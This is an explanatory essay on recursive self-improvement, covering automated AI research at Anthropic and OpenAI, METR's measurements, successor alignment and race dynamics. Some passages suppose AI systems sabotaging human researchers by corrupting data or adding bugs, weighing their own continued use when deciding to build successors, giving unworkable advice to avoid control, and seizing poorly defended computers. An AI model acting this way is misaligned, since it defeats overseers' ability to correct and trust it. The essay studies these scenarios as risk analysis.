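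The index doesn't measure speed either. Suppose the work Claude leads used to take 26 percent of everyone's time and now takes none, while the rest takes as long as before. The company would work about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The real speedup could be higher because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or lower because someone has to supervise the work Claude leads.

### OpenAI's research intern

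OpenAI had published its own figures earlier that month in *Research acceleration* (2026). The company said it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

By mid-August, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for a total of 3.1 working days for every day a person worked. Before June, the agents' total had been smaller than the people's. This measures how long the agents ran, not how much they achieved. OpenAI used another AI system to judge whether the agents had succeeded at their tasks. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but someone had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four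 to eight hours.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' writing by type of work. In January it was mostly code for research and infrastructure. By August the agents were writing more of every type, especially technical help and monitoring of experiments, but high-level planning was still a tiny share. That share is hard to interpret because a decision about what to build may take only a sentence, while the code takes thousands of lines. But OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

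OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. Its compute supply had also grown a great deal, so AI isn't the only cause of the increase. OpenAI expects overall progress to increase less than individual measures such as this one.

In July 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model and had saved researchers several weeks. This is useful work, but it doesn't show a system creating something more intelligent than itself.

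### Research without a score

AlphaEvolve and Anthropic's agents had a numerical score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research without one. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the main questions from two papers they had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so the agents couldn't have seen the answers online or in training. The researchers then graded the agents' work as they would any conference paper.

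One question was about the personalities that language models can adopt and how to control them. The other was how a certain kind of model for tables of data could detect when new data differed from what it was used to. The agents had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on running Claude, and powerful chips for experiments.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed earlier research, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The researchers helped with logistics, such as a bug in the agents' software, and asked for a clearer rewrite at the end.

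The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early ones. But the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them for less interesting ones when the tests failed. In one case the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the other, it tried a few signals that might reveal a change in the data and concluded that no such signal existed.

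Checking the work didn't solve the problem. The agents could ask another copy of Claude to review their drafts, and over many rounds it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but listed them among minor ones. The agents responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims, although they needed to start again. They still had more than half of their budget for running Claude when they finished.

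The reviewer correctly judged that the papers were not good enough, but this didn't help the agents write better ones. Kirgis and colleagues think this may be a generation-verification gap that developers could use in training. But both papers were bad, so the experiment couldn't show whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one.

The researchers also asked a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to study records of earlier attempts and improve the agents' scaffold. It made sweeping changes based on single examples, and none of them seemed to fix the main problems. ELITE improved coding agents in much the same way, but on tasks with clear right answers.

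Kirgis and colleagues tested only two questions, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. The lead researchers say they were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. To check whether the agents' software had caused the failures, the team repeated one test with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software. That agent used up its budget in just over two days and failed in most of the same ways, though it found a more realistic dataset. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited the model's ability to do advanced AI research.

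If continuing the chain requires open-ended research, the results suggest that present systems couldn't do it alone. Anthropic doubts that such research is usually needed. It argues that breakthroughs such as the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much progress in AI depends on the kind of research they tested.

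The disagreement is therefore partly about what designing a better AI system involves. If it mostly involves improving things that are easy to measure, machines already do a large part of it. But someone still has to notice when a measure is no longer useful, as Anthropic's researchers did when the agents' method worked less well on full-sized models.

### How long a task AI can complete

METR has tried to measure AI progress on a single scale, the time a task takes a person. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR's original study combined three sets of tasks, ranging from a few seconds of a programmer's work to problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

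Anthropic puts the horizon at about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. The horizon used to double about every seven months and has recently doubled about every four, so its growth has been faster than exponential.

METR put the time horizon of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the upper limit of what it can measure without adding longer tasks. The original version of the test is therefore of little use for judging whether later models are improving even faster.

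Longer horizons also don't show what caused the improvement, since companies have been adding chips and researchers too. The failures that Kirgis and colleagues observed don't contradict METR's results, because a 16-hour task isn't the same as a research project that took its authors months.

### Whether progress is speeding up

Anthropic's estimates of how much AI speeds up its research rose during 2026. In April, it put the effect "well short of" a sustained doubling in the pace of progress, in a passage Kwa quotes from the system card for Mythos Preview, a document about the model's abilities and risks. In August, the company thought AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). September's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an estimate of at least 1.5 times,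 according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

In November 2026, METR published an outside assessment based on Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. Mowshowitz reports that METR found the abilities of Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the speedup. It also concluded that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training models, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

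METR's figure, which sounds higher than Anthropic's, uses a different baseline. Anthropic estimated how much faster its research was than it would have been without AI. METR compared the present with the past, when the company also had fewer chips. Suppose progress used to run at 10 points a year and now runs at 20, and AI accounts for 6 of the extra 10 points. Progress is then twice as fast as before, but only 20/14 ≈ 1.4 times as fast as it would be without AI.

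A doubling in pace also does not by itself show that progress will keep accelerating. The table gives three ways a model's yearly gains might develop, in points on some scale of ability.

| Pattern | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single jump | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| A faster but steady pace | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| A pace that keeps rising | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |

After two years, all three look the same. Only a pace that keeps rising matches an intelligence explosion. In September 2026, the writer Ramez Naam looked at the laboratories' charts and saw a higher level but not a rising rate. Mowshowitz accepts that the released models alone could be read as showing a jump with Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate. He argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out, because including them raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about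 1.9 times.

That is a good argument against a single jump, but it is consistent with both a faster steady pace and one that keeps rising. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is the most important finding for the argument about returns, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic removed the analysis from the published version.

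METR acknowledges in its summary, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that readers have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Much of the omitted evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. McCandlish defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

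There is now strong evidence that AI speeds up the work of building AI, and fairly good evidence that this has sped up progress at one leading company. The evidence on whether each increase in pace will lead to another is much weaker. A doubled pace also falls far short of an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define it. Further measurements at Anthropic could distinguish between the patterns in the table, especially if they showed the pace rising again while the company's staff and supply of chips grew little.

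## What would follow

Good began his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. The filmmaker James Barrat notes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote Good usually omit this sentence. They also tend to leave out his condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it.

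That condition is hard to meet because people who didn't already know how to control the machine would need its advice, but could rely on that advice only if the machine was already docile. A machine with other aims could give advice that doesn't work, and people might not be able to tell.

In 1962 Good was hopeful. He wanted a single machine eventually, controlled by the United Nations. If America and Russia each built one, he expected the two machines to hold a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and decide to join together. By 1998 he had changed his mind. In a biographical note for an award, which his assistant later gave to Barrat, he wrote that he now suspected the word "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

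### Will the successor want what its maker wants?

AI researchers use the term "alignment" for the problem of getting a system to pursue the aims its makers intend. Pursuing an aim here means only reliably acting to achieve it. If an intelligence explosion takes 49 generations, as in the earlier example, the problem arises 49 times, and the maker is a machine every time except the first.

There is some reason to expect a machine to try to pass on its aims to its successor. *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014) compares designing a successor to being offered a brain implant that would raise your IQ but make you want to kill your loved ones. Hardly anyone would accept the implant, because people judge a change by the aims they have now. A machine that judged changes the same way would reject a successor that didn't share its aims.

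Attempts to give a successor the right values could still fail. Chalmers imagines a crisis in which saving the world requires a powerful successor immediately, with no time to get its values right. He adds that unforeseen consequences are always possible. Errors could also compound. According to the theoretical analysis in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020), an agent that modifies itself and does not always choose the best action can drift exponentially from its original aims.

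A successor might also reject its maker's aims for good reasons. Immanuel Kant thought that a fully rational being would be fully moral, so if intelligence brings rationality with it, an intelligence explosion might bring a "morality explosion". David Hume thought that a perfectly rational being could still want anything. Chalmers leans towards Hume but isn't certain. If Kant was right, people would find it harder to control the values of later machines but would have less need to.

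AI systems could also do the research on alignment. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, considers having fairly advanced systems, ones that people can already trust, find ways to make better systems safe. If the trusted systems have no adequate plan, people may need more capable ones. Those may not have a plan either, and the process could repeat until people reach the limit of what they can make safe. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, goes further and calls fully automated alignment research a contradiction in terms, because people must first build the system that takes over the research. That is the last alignment work people will ever do, and they have to get it right without the system's help.

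### A machine that will not replace itself

A machine that can't be sure of its successor's aims may prefer not to build one. Good described a version of this problem in 1962, writing that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a much better one. He proposed letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

Chalmers thought motives were the most likely obstacle to an explosion, and he saw a use for this reluctance. People could give the first AI systems a strong aversion to creating other AI systems, study them carefully and only then decide whether to build the next generation, which would have the same aversion. He called this a "cautious intelligence explosion" and admitted that it was far from foolproof.

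The economist Joshua Gans argued that no one may need to add the aversion. In his model, described in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), a machine that could switch on a more powerful one faces the same control problem as the people who switched it on. If the more powerful machine would take everything from the first, the first leaves it off. The law professor Peter Salib makes a broader case in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He considers Gans's assumptions too strong, because they allow self-improvement only through specialised power-seeking systems and rule out any solution to the alignment problem.

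Suppose a machine aims to maximise the number of paper clips it makes itself. It builds a better machine and copies its aim exactly. The new machine then aims to maximise the number it makes itself, so the two compete for steel, and the better one will probably win.

Salib thinks Good's answer fails too, because a system can come out of training with a different aim from the one its makers rewarded. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which took one key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key helped. When the researchers later provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI kept collecting keys it didn't need. Similarly, a machine rewarded for making paper clips might learn to value bending metal into the right shape. If it then retrained itself to make more paper clips, it might come to value casting them instead,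 which would be a disaster by the original machine's standards. The machine couldn't easily prevent this by writing its real aim into the new version, because that aim is spread across billions of weights that it can't read any better than engineers can.

Salib argues that whether a machine holds back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: seeing this danger, improving itself and solving the alignment problem. He expects them in that order because each seems harder than the last. Most people can understand the danger, only a few can improve the best AI, and nobody has solved alignment. So he predicts that progress will level off for a while at about the human level, at least if the machines can control it. They might even work together to slow human researchers by corrupting their data or adding bugs to their code.

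The argument is good but limited, because a machine could make many improvements with little risk of changing its aims, such as replacing a slow sorting method with merge sort or moving to faster chips. Salib accepts that better hardware is relatively safe, though he thinks a large change in speed alone might alter a machine's priorities.

Refusing to improve may not be safe for the machine either. Salib points out that developers tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. Suppose a machine estimates that it has a 10 percent chance of staying in use if it does nothing, and that a successor it builds has a 40 percent chance of sharing its aims. It should then build the successor, even though the successor will probably have different aims.

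The opposing view is that more intelligence makes almost any aim easier to achieve. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concludes that AI systems able to improve themselves probably will, though not necessarily in ways people would like.

Salib's argument also applies only to machines that decide whether to improve. Claude already does a growing share of Anthropic's work on its own successors because people ask it to. Salib allows that people could push AI well past the human level in this way. If some systems refused, developers could train them differently or use others, so improvement would tend to continue through whichever systems objected least.

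### One winner or many

If machines do build their successors, the gains might stay with whoever owns the first such machine or spread through the economy. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this on a blog in late 2008, and MIRI published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, in 2013. "Foom" is slang for very rapid self-improvement.

Hanson imagines a company called UberTool that owns a set of tools, each useful for improving the others. The company keeps its improvements secret until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. He asks what would persuade an investor that this could work.

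The closest real case Hanson knows of is that of the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed the public a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Few groups have had such a lead in such an important technology, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concludes that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. Competitors can also copy what they see, which Hanson thinks is why farming and industry did not leave one group as far ahead as some earlier innovations had.

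Yudkowsky replied that the outcome depends on how directly a competitor's output helps it produce more, and on how much one success helps with the next. He thinks these two factors explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. A computer mouse makes a programmer's work easier without making the programmer more intelligent, whereas an AI that improves its own design becomes a better designer for the next round. Such an AI might also take over poorly defended computers on the internet and then defend them against rivals.

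The speed of growth also matters, because it determines how large a lead in ability a given lead in time produces. Suppose one company is three months ahead of another on the same path. If ability doubles every year, the leader is 19 percent more capable. If it doubles every month, the leader is eight times as capable, and a rival that could easily have caught up in the first case might have no chance.

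So far, events fit Hanson's view better. In the same month, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported large advances in automating their research, and Conitzer lists four start-ups working on recursive self-improvement or something close to it. But companies can keep what they learn to themselves, as Anthropic did when it removed commercially sensitive details from METR's assessment. People still do much of the important work at every company, so nobody has yet tested Yudkowsky's claim about systems that improve themselves without human help.

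### If only part of the argument holds

Machines might become slightly better than the best human researchers and then stop improving. Companies could still run millions of copies at high speed. Chalmers thinks that a limited gain in intelligence, combined with a large gain in speed, would have at least some of the effects of an explosion.

In 1962, Good thought that even if machines never became very intelligent, they would still be "merely fantastically useful" for finding information. They would translate languages and write music and poetry, though most of it would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted people. They would also transform scientific research and trade. This is a fair description of the language models of the early 2020s, which people built without an intelligence explosion.

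Alternatively, machines might become far more intelligent but still have to wait for the rest of the world. Conitzer quotes Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which points out that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use or bring an election forward. If a drug takes three years to design and seven to test, designing it instantly would still leave seven years of testing. But if companies could find enough patients, they could test many more drugs at once, so the number of new drugs might rise a great deal even though each still took years.

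Such delays would hold back some consequences more than others. A program looking for security holes can test an idea on a computer in seconds, so better cyberattacks could arrive long before better medicines.

Conitzer thinks people often talk past each other because they imagine different outcomes. One is a much more powerful version of today's AI, which easily proves theorems and breaks into computers but mostly stays in the digital world. Another is AI that runs factories and robots, for reasons people can still follow. In the most extreme outcome, AI acts on ideas that people can't grasp, and asking people for their opinion would be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. Conitzer doesn't know of anyone who has shown which outcome to expect. The passage he quotes from Anthropic seems to describe one of the milder ones.

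### How much probability is enough

Thorstad says belief in an intelligence explosion helped shift donations within effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, from global health towards preventing catastrophes that could end humanity's future. He doubts that intelligence can grow fast enough for long enough to cause an explosion, so he thinks some of these priorities should change.

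This applies to hopeful predictions too. Some people expect an explosion to make it possible to copy a person's mind into a computer, and companies already offer to freeze people until then. The longer the wait, the more likely the company is to fail or the method to become obsolete. Thorstad also thinks that "windfall clauses", in which AI companies promise to share extreme profits, are still important but less urgent if growth is slower.

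The best-known argument that AI could end humanity, from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, relies on an intelligence explosion to explain how one system could quickly gain overwhelming power. Carlsmith and others have made arguments that don't rely on one. Thorstad welcomes this but thinks these proponents have more to prove. If AI improves slowly, rivals and governments have time to respond. If it is less powerful, proponents must explain how abilities such as hacking and persuasion could destroy humanity, when even all the world's nuclear weapons probably could not. And if the danger is distant, later generations may be better placed to handle it, because they will know more and may be richer.

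Chalmers takes the opposite view and says that even a small chance of an explosion is enough reason to think hard about it. A rough calculation shows both why this is attractive and what it leaves out. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that an explosion kills all 8 billion people, and a $10 billion programme would reduce that chance by a tenth. The expected number of lives saved is

8 billion × 0.01 × 0.1 = 8 million

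That comes to $1,250 per life, without counting future generations. If the chance is one in 100,000 instead, the cost rises to $1.25 million per life, and many health charities would do far more good with the money. A modest probability can therefore justify the spending, though a tiny one may not. The result depends just as much on whether the programme would work, and nobody has good evidence for the figure of a tenth.

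Thorstad's point about waiting has weakened since his 2024 paper. Even if OpenAI misses its 2028 target for an automated AI researcher by years, the problem would still fall to this generation. His point that slower growth gives people time to respond still holds.

### Whether to go ahead

Some people inside AI companies concluded in 2026 that the companies were moving too fast. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September. Conitzer quotes his claim that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

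At an AI safety event a month later, Conitzer joined a working group that had to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would make sense. The group's long list ranged from fixing security holes in computer systems to making sure that AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

Some people at the event compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had. Conitzer checks this with a simple game. Each of two players gains 1 by starting recursive self-improvement, and a start by either causes harm r to both. If both start, the harm to each may double to 2r, or it may stay at r, for example because such systems either always end humanity or never do. The table shows what sensible players would do and how each would fare compared with neither starting.

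| Harm r | If the harms add up | If a second start adds no harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Both start and gain 0.5 | Both start and gain 0.75 |
| 3/4 | Both start and lose 0.5 | Both start and gain 0.25 |
| 3/2 | Neither starts | Neither starts, or both start and lose 0.5 |

Only the case with r = 3/4 and harms that add up is a prisoner's dilemma. In that case, each player would gain by breaking a promise to hold back, so an agreement would need some means of enforcement. In the bottom right case, neither player wants to start alone, but each might as well join in if the other is going ahead. Both would hold back if each were confident that the other would. Conitzer believes people understand the risks too poorly to say what r is.

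Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, worried that governments move too slowly. In June, his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. In September, his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators. Sam Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would do the same, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Evaluators could help in both of Conitzer's difficult cases, because they could tell each company whether its rivals were keeping their promises.

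Others saw less need to slow down. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). President Trump promised never to hold AI back, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). In Conitzer's game, a player who believes r is as low as 1/4 should go ahead whatever the other player does, and should prefer both players going ahead to neither doing so.
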